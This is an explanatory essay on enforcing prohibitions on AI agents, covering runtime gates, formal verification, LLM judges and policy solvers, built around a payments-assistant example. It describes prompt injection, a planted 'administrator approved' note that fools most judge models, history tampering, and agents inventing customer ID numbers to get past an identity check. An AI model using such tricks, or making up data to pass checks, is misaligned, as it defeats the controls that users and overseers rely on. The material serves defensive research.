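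The check works because it reduces infinitely many situations to a finite number. Once a total has passed the cap, its exact value no longer matters. For a cap of 1,000 euros, counted in cents, there are only 100,002 cases to distinguish: every total from 0 to 100,000 cents, and "more than that". The check also needs to consider only one recipient, because recipients don't affect one another. If the cap can ever block a payment, it can do so in a run with a single recipient. The memory the check needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, which puts the problem in the class called PSPACE, but the time it needs may grow much faster.

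Resetting a daily total to zero at midnight would put the cap outside the class that Ray's result covers, because the total would decrease. Ray instead uses a new counter for each combination of recipient and day. Refunds that lower the total would also put a cap outside the class. A gate could still enforce such a cap, but Ray's result would no longer guarantee the check.

### The three prohibitions in formal terms

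To state the payments assistant's rules precisely, let pay(*r*, *a*, *d*) mean paying *a* euros to recipient *r* on day *d*, send(*r*, *m*) mean sending message *m* to recipient *r*, and read(*f*) mean reading file *f*. The event revoke occurs when the user withdraws access.

1. Payment cap: for every *r* and *d*, the amounts in all events pay(*r*, *a*, *d*) add up to at most 1,000.
2. Folder rule: after any event read(*f*) with *f* in the confidential folder, every send or pay event has an approved recipient.
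3. Revocation rule: no send or pay event comes after a revoke event.

In this form all three are safety properties, and a gate can enforce them if it has the right facts. For the cap, it needs the recipient's identity, the amount, the total already paid, and the date from a clock that the assistant can't change. The formal version also shows that "per day" permits a payment of 1,000 euros at 23:59 and another at 00:01, so the same recipient can get 2,000 euros in two minutes.

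The revocation rule needs only one stored bit, which records whether the user has withdrawn access. Defining a send event is harder. Schneider warned that a rule against sending works only if its definition covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. For the assistant, these might include calendar invitations and shared documents. The definition must also specify when a queued email counts as sent. If it counts as sent when it enters the queue, an email queued before the revocation can leave afterward without breaking the formal rule, though the user would probably see that as a violation.

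The folder rule has changed the most. The user wanted to keep the folder's contents from unapproved recipients, but the formal version restricts every message the assistant sends after reading a confidential file. This version covers paraphrases and payment references, and the gate needs only the list of approved recipients and a record of which files the assistant has opened. But after reading one confidential file, the assistant can't book a table at a restaurant that isn't on the list.

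### Rules that need a fallible judge

A less restrictive folder rule would block a message only if it revealed something confidential. Ray's example has a similar rule that forbids emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. No exact test exists for "contains personal data", so the gate has to use a judge, usually a language model, to give each email a risk score. The gate blocks emails whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces *misses* (violations that get through) but increases *false blocks* (legitimate actions that the gate stops).

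By the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks for any tolerated rate of misses. Better information can lower that minimum, but combining several judges or processing their scores more cleverly can't if they use the same information. Even a low miss rate adds up over many attempts. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one violation gets through is about 64%.

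Ray measured the trade-off by having 23 judges score 97 ordinary requests and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. Depending on the judge, an attack scored higher than an ordinary request 66% to 86% of the time, and larger models weren't consistently better. Ray then set thresholds using a statistical method meant to keep the rate of missed attacks below a target. With a 5% target, the method blocked everything for every judge. This was due more to the small sample than to the judges, because half the data contained only about 17 attacks, too few to support a 5% limit. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary requests.

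The judges in that test had only the text of each request. In another test, Ray gave them pairs of identical actions and told them whether each instruction came from the user or from untrusted material. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action a higher score in 116 of 123 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only 15. Knowing where an instruction came from can help a great deal if the judge is good enough to use that information.

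Ray also put judges in front of a working agent for 949 runs each. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 runs. With the 3-billion-parameter judge as the gate, they succeeded in 4, but the gate blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a larger judge and a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls, but attacks succeeded in 30 runs, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

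Blocking an action also changes what an agent does next. In a smaller rerun, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but five attacks that had failed without it succeeded with it. A judge's scores on a fixed list of actions therefore can't show how well the gate will work in use.

Attackers can also target the judge. Ray added a short note to the text that the judges read, with the claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Two of the other three, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer attacks with the note, though the difference may be due to chance. The note has no effect on the cap or the revocation rule, because neither depends on a judge's reading of the text.

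### When a correct rule misses its purpose

A gate can enforce a rule perfectly and still fail to prevent what the user was worried about. The payment cap limits what each recipient gets in a day, so the assistant can pay 1,000 euros to each of five recipients. The user loses 5,000 euros even though every payment passes the check and the proof of the cap is correct.

Sankar and colleagues measured a similar gap. They took the written policies of simulated customer-service desks and translated the parts that a gate on tool calls could enforce into formal rules. Agents made at least 33 calls that broke these rules without the gate, and none with it. But a language model that reviewed the runs still found violations of the written policy in 5.6% of runs with the gate, down from 9.7% without it. These percentages are approximate, because the reviewer was one of the models in the test and could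 be wrong.

How much of a policy a developer can formalise depends on its content. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined three agent benchmarks and judged that fixed rules could enforce 74% of their security and safety requirements, often just by checking a tool's inputs. Fixed rules could not enforce some requirements, such as those about an agent's tone or manner. A task may also be unsafe even when the list of permitted actions is fully formalised. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that most existing systems verify single actions and that none reliably verifies whole tasks at scale.

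Schneider advises looking for such gaps by working out what a formal rule implies and comparing that with what its writer intended. Under the payment cap, the most that can leave the account in one day is 1,000 euros times the number of recipients, which the rule doesn't limit. A second rule could cap the day's total at, say, 2,000 euros, and a gate could enforce it by keeping one more running total. But that rule would also block the third payment on a day when the user owes three people 900 euros each, so the user has to decide whether that is worse than leaving the daily total unlimited.

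## Can the model itself be proved unable to act?

Once a prohibition is stated exactly, a developer could try to prove that the model itself never breaks it. Researchers can already prove such facts about small networks that advise aircraft and about some image classifiers. For large language models, the nearest equivalent is a bound on the probability of a forbidden response to a single prompt.

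A trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so in principle people can reason about it like any other program. The standard statement to prove is that for every input in a set *X*, the output lies outside a set *B*. For the payments assistant, *X* could be every conversation up to a certain length, and *B* every request to pay more than 1,000 euros at once.

Both sets need exact definitions. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if people could define correct behaviour exactly, they would probably not need a network. A prohibition requires less, since only the forbidden outputs need a definition. But if software can test whether an output belongs to *B*, a gate can block that output directly. A proof about the network would therefore add few prohibitions to those a gate can already enforce. Its main advantage is that the limit would hold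 without a gate, for example after someone copied the model to another machine.

### A small network worked by hand

Many networks consist of *ReLU* neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tiny network turns one input *x*, between −1 and 1, into a payment *y* in thousands of euros:

- *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*)
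- *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −*x*)
- *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

The aim is to prove that *y* is never more than 1. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's values one layer at a time. Both *x* and −*x* lie in [−1, 1], so *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> both lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. These bounds always contain the true range, so an upper bound of 1 would have proved the claim. Because the upper bound is 2, the method can't rule out a payment of 2,000 euros.

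In fact *y* is the absolute value of *x*, which never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be positive. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler case in which *x* is in [0, 1] and interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

The error also tends to grow from layer to layer, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a second layer has neurons max(0, *y*) and max(0, *y* − 1), and the output *z* is the first minus the second. Since the true range of *y* is [0, 1], *z* always equals *y* and has the same range. But interval bounds put the two neurons in [0, 2] and [0, 1], which puts *z* in [−1, 2]. The estimated range was twice as wide as the true range after one layer, and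 is three times as wide after two.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the error here. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*<sub>2</sub> is 0 and *y* lies in [0, 1]. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *y* again lies in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the limit. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) splits input ranges this way because narrower ranges give smaller errors. A verifier can also split on whether each neuron is on or off, but *n* neurons can produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, which is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 neurons.

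### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

The best-known early success involved networks of that size. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints so that it splits on a neuron only when it has to. The paper applied this method to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network took five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a wrong answer somewhere between the tested points.

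For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice was never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The method also found an input on which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table it was meant to replace. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

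Verification tools have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks within 116 seconds each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, where "settled" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample.

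| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | Advice meets a rule for a range of positions and speeds | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence's rewordings | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after limited changes to pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
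| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters, the values set during training, is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of the questions about it involve changing only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks. The organisers of the transformer benchmark had also removed the easiest questions, so 123 out of 200 understates what the tool can do on typical questions.

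A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the benchmark contains few if any questions with known counterexamples, so it can't be used to catch a tool that wrongly declares properties proved. ACT gave 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN had one result, out of more than 3,000, that the organisers counted as incorrect. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on approximate numbers.

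Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but doing so lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, one such network classified 83.5% of the images correctly. The verifier could prove that 66.0% of the images would still be classified correctly if pixel values changed by up to 2/255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35.5% would withstand those changes.

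### Why language models are harder

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG16 and nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

The set of inputs is a bigger problem. The image properties concern small changes to one picture, whereas a prohibition on the payments assistant has to hold for every email anyone might send it. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model may need to try all of them. Methods that use the model's internal structure could avoid this, but only if the set of inputs has a compact description they can exploit.

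Some researchers have started with small changes to text, which are easier to describe than all text. The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and each property covers a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. The winning tool proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to 662. It verified only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

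*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) extends interval bounds to models such as Mamba. The influence of earlier tokens fades in these models, so the method can handle texts of any length. But its bounds cover only small numerical changes to the tokens of a given text, so they don't cover the difference between a genuine email and a fraudulent one.

Proofs about what a language model has learned are still very narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, an early language model. The proof covers a component the researchers built, not the mechanism GPT-2 had learned. It holds for a specified set of prompts, and the paper gives a counterexample outside that set.

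Many forbidden outputs also have no formal description. "Do not help anyone commit fraud" doesn't define a set of texts, since the same invoice template can serve an honest business or a dishonest one. The payment cap is easier to describe, because a request for 1,100 euros is easy to recognise. But a request for 600 euros is forbidden only if the assistant has already paid the same recipient more than 400 that day. A proof about the model would have to assume that its input always included the correct total, and someone would have to build software to keep that total.

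### Bounding the probability of a bad response

"Cannot" is also the wrong claim for most language models because of how their output is chosen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In exact arithmetic, the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so if the software picks from the full list, every possible response has some chance of appearing, including a request for 1,100 euros. The software can exclude tokens, but that limit is in the software, not the model.

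A realistic aim is therefore to prove that the probability is small. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for a single prompt. The method builds a tree of possible responses, in which each branch adds a token and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. At each step, it takes the most probable response it has not yet processed. If that response is unfinished, the method runs the model once to find the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the response is complete, a fixed program called an oracle checks whether it breaks the rule.

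Suppose that after some steps, the responses that pass have a total probability of 0.90, those that fail have 0.03, and those still undecided have 0.07. The probability of a violation is then at least 0.03 and at most 0.10, because every undecided response could fail. The user can stop at any step and still have valid bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order of exploring the tree resolves all responses above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

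The experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for three kinds of violation: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task used 300 prompts, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the method could prove that the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe if it could prove that the probability was at most 10%. For toxic text from Llama-3.3-70B, the method proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. Sampling responses at random, with the same computing limit, proved only 34 prompts risky.

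So far, the method has been better at proving that models can misbehave than that they can't. Even a "safe" verdict allows one violation in ten responses. Each verdict took about two minutes and applies only to the prompt tested, to responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and to the oracle's definition of a violation. Longer responses are much harder to cover because the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length.

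A payment request might fit within 32 tokens, but many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they make one. To handle this, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning chains and bounded the final answer after each. On the coding task, when the model had drafted code in its reasoning that passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. A bound on the final answer therefore gives information that the written reasoning does not.

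### What a clean test record shows

Testers usually go beyond one prompt by sampling many, but this gives statistical confidence rather than certainty. Suppose they run the payments assistant on 3,000 independently chosen tasks and see no violations. If the true violation rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1% and smaller for any higher rate. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%.

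In general, *n* clean runs give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The bound applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the tests. Testers who used ordinary emails have learned almost nothing about how the assistant will respond to one that an attacker has spent a week refining. The assistant might obey that email every time, and the attacker can send it as often as they like. Each new version of the model must also be tested again, because the earlier results came from a different system.

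BEAVER can be combined with this kind of sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial prompts and used the results to estimate the share of the collection that was risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task were risky for every model. The result for each prompt is exact, and only the step from 300 prompts to the full collection is statistical. The estimate does not cover kinds of prompts that are missing from the collection.

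### The argument from undecidability

Some researchers argue that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI system safe, whatever resources are available. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

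Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever make a forbidden payment. For any program *Q*, we could write a new program that runs *Q* with its payments disabled, then makes a forbidden payment if *Q* finishes. We could then use the checker on the new program to find out whether *Q* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

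Alfonseca and colleagues applied the theorem to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, sets out their argument. A superintelligent system might run any program as part of its work, so guaranteeing its safety would require a way to decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible.

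CSER replies that engineers need only prove facts about one program, which they can write with the proof in mind, rather than settle questions about arbitrary programs. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers have already proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. CSER adds that developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but accepts that complex systems may still have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

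The reply refutes the claim of impossibility, but it is less helpful for language models, because nobody wrote their weights with a proof in mind. Rice's theorem still doesn't rule out a proof about them. A model with fixed weights and a maximum input length always finishes calculating the next token, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. Someone could in principle check them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

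### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that no guarantee can last for a system able to rewrite itself. The central result applies Rice's theorem to the property "this system's safety status will be the same after its next change". For a broad class of ways a system might change, no procedure can decide for every system whether it has this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

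That conclusion does not follow from the theorem. A program could start at version 1, with each version *n* printing the number *n* and then replacing itself with version *n* + 1. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet a proof by induction shows that no version prints a negative number. The same replacement method could ruin another program, as the theorem assumes, but that would not affect this proof. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all self-modifying systems, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that the result may not apply if developers restrict the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes.

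The paper raises two further objections to outside supervision: a supervisor able to understand a general AI system would itself be too complex to verify, and a simpler one would monitor only part of the system's behaviour, so it could miss violations elsewhere. These objections have force against a supervisor that is supposed to judge everything the system does, but they don't defeat the payment cap. The gate needs only addition and comparison, and if every payment passes through it, no payment can break the cap undetected.

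*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. In the paper, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and it is an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their proof uses a program that asks the system whether the program itself always finishes. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because the program would then run forever and the answer would be false. The program therefore always finishes, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their definitions are strict and that practical versions of safety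 and trust may avoid the conflict. Their result limits which questions a safe system can answer, but it doesn't show that the system must eventually do something forbidden. For example, a payments assistant can decline to answer a question about itself without making a payment.

### What the theorems do rule out

Rice's theorem does matter in practice for agents that write and run their own programs. Suppose the payments assistant writes a script to sort invoices, and a checker must decide in advance whether the script could ever break the cap. No checker can give the correct answer for every script. A developer can still build one that never approves a script that could break the cap, if it rejects every script it can't prove safe, but it will then reject some safe scripts too.

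A gate on payments avoids this choice. It can let the script run and block a request for 1,100 euros if one comes, so it doesn't have to predict whether the script will ever make one. The developer then needs a proof only about the gate, a short program written to block such requests, and not about the script or the model that wrote it.

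## Checking each action before it happens

When the payments assistant asks to send a plumber 200 euros, the gate takes seven steps:

1. It intercepts the request before the bank receives anything.
2. It parses the request into typed fields, here an account number and a whole number of cents. If a field is missing or malformed, it refuses the request.
3. It looks up the facts that the rules depend on, such as the total already paid to that account today.
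4. It evaluates the policy on those fields and facts.
5. It allows the payment or refuses it.
6. It records the decision and, if it allowed the payment, the new total.
7. It returns the bank's reply to the model or, after a refusal, the reason.

Suppose the assistant requests four payments to the plumber in one day, with the cap at 1,000 euros:

| Request (euros) | Total before | Would-be total | Decision | Total after |
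|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| 500 | 400 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| 200 | 900 | 1,100 | Block | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |

A gate that checked only the amount of each payment would have passed all four, and the plumber would have received 1,200 euros. The blocked payment must not count towards the total, or the gate would wrongly refuse the last payment. The gate also has to look up, check and update the total as one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, two 100-euro requests that arrive together when the total is 900 could both pass, bringing the total to 1,100.

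When the gate refuses an action, the reason it returns affects what the assistant does next. If the gate reports that 100 euros remain, the model may well request 100, as in the table. The gate cannot check whether the user wants to pay half an invoice.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the gate fails, for example because the database of totals is down. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes gates that let the request through, so that a bug in a gate never stops legitimate work. The gate in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks the request. A cap that is meant to always hold needs a gate that blocks requests when it fails, because otherwise anyone who can crash the gate can get past the cap.

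### Rules about one request

The simplest policies are fixed permissions. Cedar, a language that AWS released as open source, describes each request by who is asking, the action, its target, and the context. It allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. People without specialist training can read the rules, and the same request in the same context always gets the same answer. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents. One reason, according to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), is that a program can always work out how two Cedar policies differ.

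Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so to apply the payment cap, the developer has to store the day's total elsewhere and pass it in with each request. The rule is then one comparison, but the guarantee also depends on the software that keeps the total.

AgentSpec and Progent are rule languages for agents. An AgentSpec rule specifies the kind of action that triggers it, a condition to test and a response. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) lists typical rules for such systems: refuse a transfer above some amount, limit the agent to the tools its task needs, or ask the user before deleting anything. These rules are quick to write and suit many prohibitions. Some of the systems can also track earlier events, but developers have to program the tracking separately for each application, which makes it hard to audit or reuse.

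### Rules about the order of events

Temporal logic gives rules about history a standard form. Kekatos and colleagues use a version that can refer to particular objects and to lengths of time. One of their rules is

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

which means that at every moment, for every action *a*, if *a* is destructive, then someone approved *a* at some earlier time. An existing program called MonPoly can check a record of events against any rule in this form, so the developer writes only the rule. With a time limit added, the same pattern can require consent within the past 24 hours.

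Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules on recorded runs, so no live agent was blocked. Each rule requires some earlier approval for a class of risky action, such as moving money or sending data out. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. In the banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, so a gate that used them would have stopped most legitimate banking.

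The cause was that AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. The condition "approved earlier" was therefore never true, and the rules just flagged every risky type of action. A list of keywords would have worked as well. The result is weak evidence of how temporal rules would work in a system that records approvals, but it shows that a developer has to build that record first.

Attackers can also tamper with the history. A rule might allow a payment only if the recipient's account number appeared earlier in the history. An attacker who planted one line in text that the agent reads could defeat a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without flagging more ordinary runs.

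### Verifying a plan before the first step

A gate that checks one request at a time may detect a problem too late. In the plumber's case, it had already let 900 euros through when the 200-euro request arrived. If the assistant had submitted all four payments as a plan, software could have reported the excess before any money moved, and the user could have chosen which payment to drop.

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes its plan as a chart of steps, with a tool request at each step and conditions for moving to the next. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that on every path through the chart, each tool gets valid inputs and the agent never gets stuck or breaks a rule. In one example, an airline's policy requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has already been flown. The agent's plan checks only whether the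 booking is less than 24 hours old, so the proof fails, and the agent has to repair the plan before it can use any tool.

Soteria also has a gate that checks every request, because an agent can depart from its plan and Dafny sometimes fails to complete a proof. In a test on 50 airline tasks, verified plans without the gate led to 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the gate reduced both counts to zero. So the gate provides the guarantee, while the plan helps the agent find another permitted step when the gate refuses a request.

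The main cost is computing. In conversations, Soteria writes a new plan at each turn, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents. On longer tasks that needed only one plan, using Soteria was cheaper than running the agent alone, because the agent wasted fewer steps.

### Waiting for more evidence

Kairos, the system from Hempel and colleagues, holds back doubtful actions and does not need a complete plan. Its policy can release an action's effect, refuse it or defer it. For example, suppose a web page tells a programming agent to install a small script that will run whenever the agent saves its work. Many projects legitimately use such scripts, so the policy can't classify this one as safe or harmful. Kairos defers the installation by putting the script in a private copy of the files, and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work,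 the script runs and tries to send out a secret key. The policy refuses that request, and a reviewer, by default a language model, discards the script, using the attempt as evidence.

The delay for each operation is about two milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. But an agent may build on a step that the reviewer later rejects, and Kairos can't defer a payment whose result the agent needs.

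### Asking a person

The reviewer can also be a person. This seems the safest choice for actions that no rule can classify, and many agents ask the user before each risky step. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best published data on how well this works, reporting that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

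A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, which is a model trained to recognise dangerous commands, automatically blocked 89% of the same commands.

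Anthropic was using these results to justify switching users to its automatic check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session suggests that each extra question makes the answers less reliable. The classifier missed 11% of the commands, so it doesn't justify saying that a system "cannot" do something either. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

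Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than safety, but they show that people read plans. This is a reason for the payments assistant to ask for approval rarely and only about something substantial, such as a new recipient or the week's list of payments, and to check the cap by arithmetic instead of asking the user.

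### Whether blocking helps or hurts the task

Reddy and colleagues found that gates that refuse some actions can raise an agent's success rate, although a refusal may also leave the agent unable to finish its task. They tested GPT-4o-mini, an older budget model, on 50 customer-service tasks for an airline, where the tools carried out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the agent had left the database in the wrong state and no tool had reported an error. Four short gates, which checked each request against the policy and the database, raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

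The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking may be unable to restore it, so refusing the cancellation keeps a correct result possible. One gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, accounted for nearly all the improvement and was right all 161 times it blocked a request. Another was right only 5% of the time. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, success on the airline tasks rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

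*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from tests of two small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on airline and retail tasks. A checker intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of runs, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a refusal, the agents succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Many invented a customer's identification number to get past the identity check. The checking also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

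*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey, lists this verifier tax among its main findings but gives it the lowest grade for certainty because it rests on a single study. That study is also limited as evidence about gates, because it shows a weak model failing to supervise itself. The checker was the same small model as the agent, working from a written policy, and after three refusals in a row the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway. The low rate of recovery is more informative, since an agent blocked by any gate has to work out what to do next.

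Soteria addresses that problem directly, and He and colleagues report 1.7 times the success rate of the best alternative. They tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks and compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other kinds of guard, including AgentSpec. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much depends on the task:

| Tasks | Unguarded: completed | Unguarded: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed without a violation |
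|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The 1.7-fold figure counts a task as a success only if the agent broke no rule. Averaged over every combination of model and benchmark, Soteria succeeded in 47% of tasks and the best alternative in 27%. If tasks completed with a violation also count, the best alternative reaches 40%, and the gain shrinks to about 1.2-fold. On files and documents, the unguarded Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than the guarded one, but it broke a rule in most of them.

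Soteria's zero violations are also less surprising because the gate enforces the same formulas that the scoring uses. He and colleagues corrected some of those formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result therefore shows that the gate applied its formulas, but not that they cover the airline's whole policy.

### Searching a policy for mistakes

A gate applies a badly written policy as faithfully as a good one, so the author needs to find the mistakes before agents start using it. One method is to give the policy to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Let Allow(*x*) mean that the policy allows request *x*, and Forbid(*x*) that the author wants *x* forbidden. The author asks the solver for an *x* that satisfies

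Allow(*x*) ∧ Forbid(*x*)

If the solver finds a request that the policy allows but the author's list forbids, the author has a concrete example of the mistake. If it proves that no such request exists, the policy allows nothing on the list.

Suppose someone writes a payment cap as "allow if the total so far is at most 1,000 and the new amount is at most 1,000". The cap should forbid any request that would bring the total above 1,000. A solver looking for a forbidden request that the rule allows might return a total of 600 and an amount of 500, which add up to 1,100. If the rule instead compares the sum with 1,000, the solver can prove that it allows no forbidden requests.

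Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a mistake that is easier to miss. A rule allows network ports 80 and 443 for systems in production, and an AI agent shortens it to "in production and port 80, or port 443". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. Google's tool uses a solver called Z3 to compare the two versions and finds that they differ on port 443 outside production. Tests written for production systems would have missed this. The tool can also return "inconclusive", for instance when a rule calls a function that the tool can't translate into logic.

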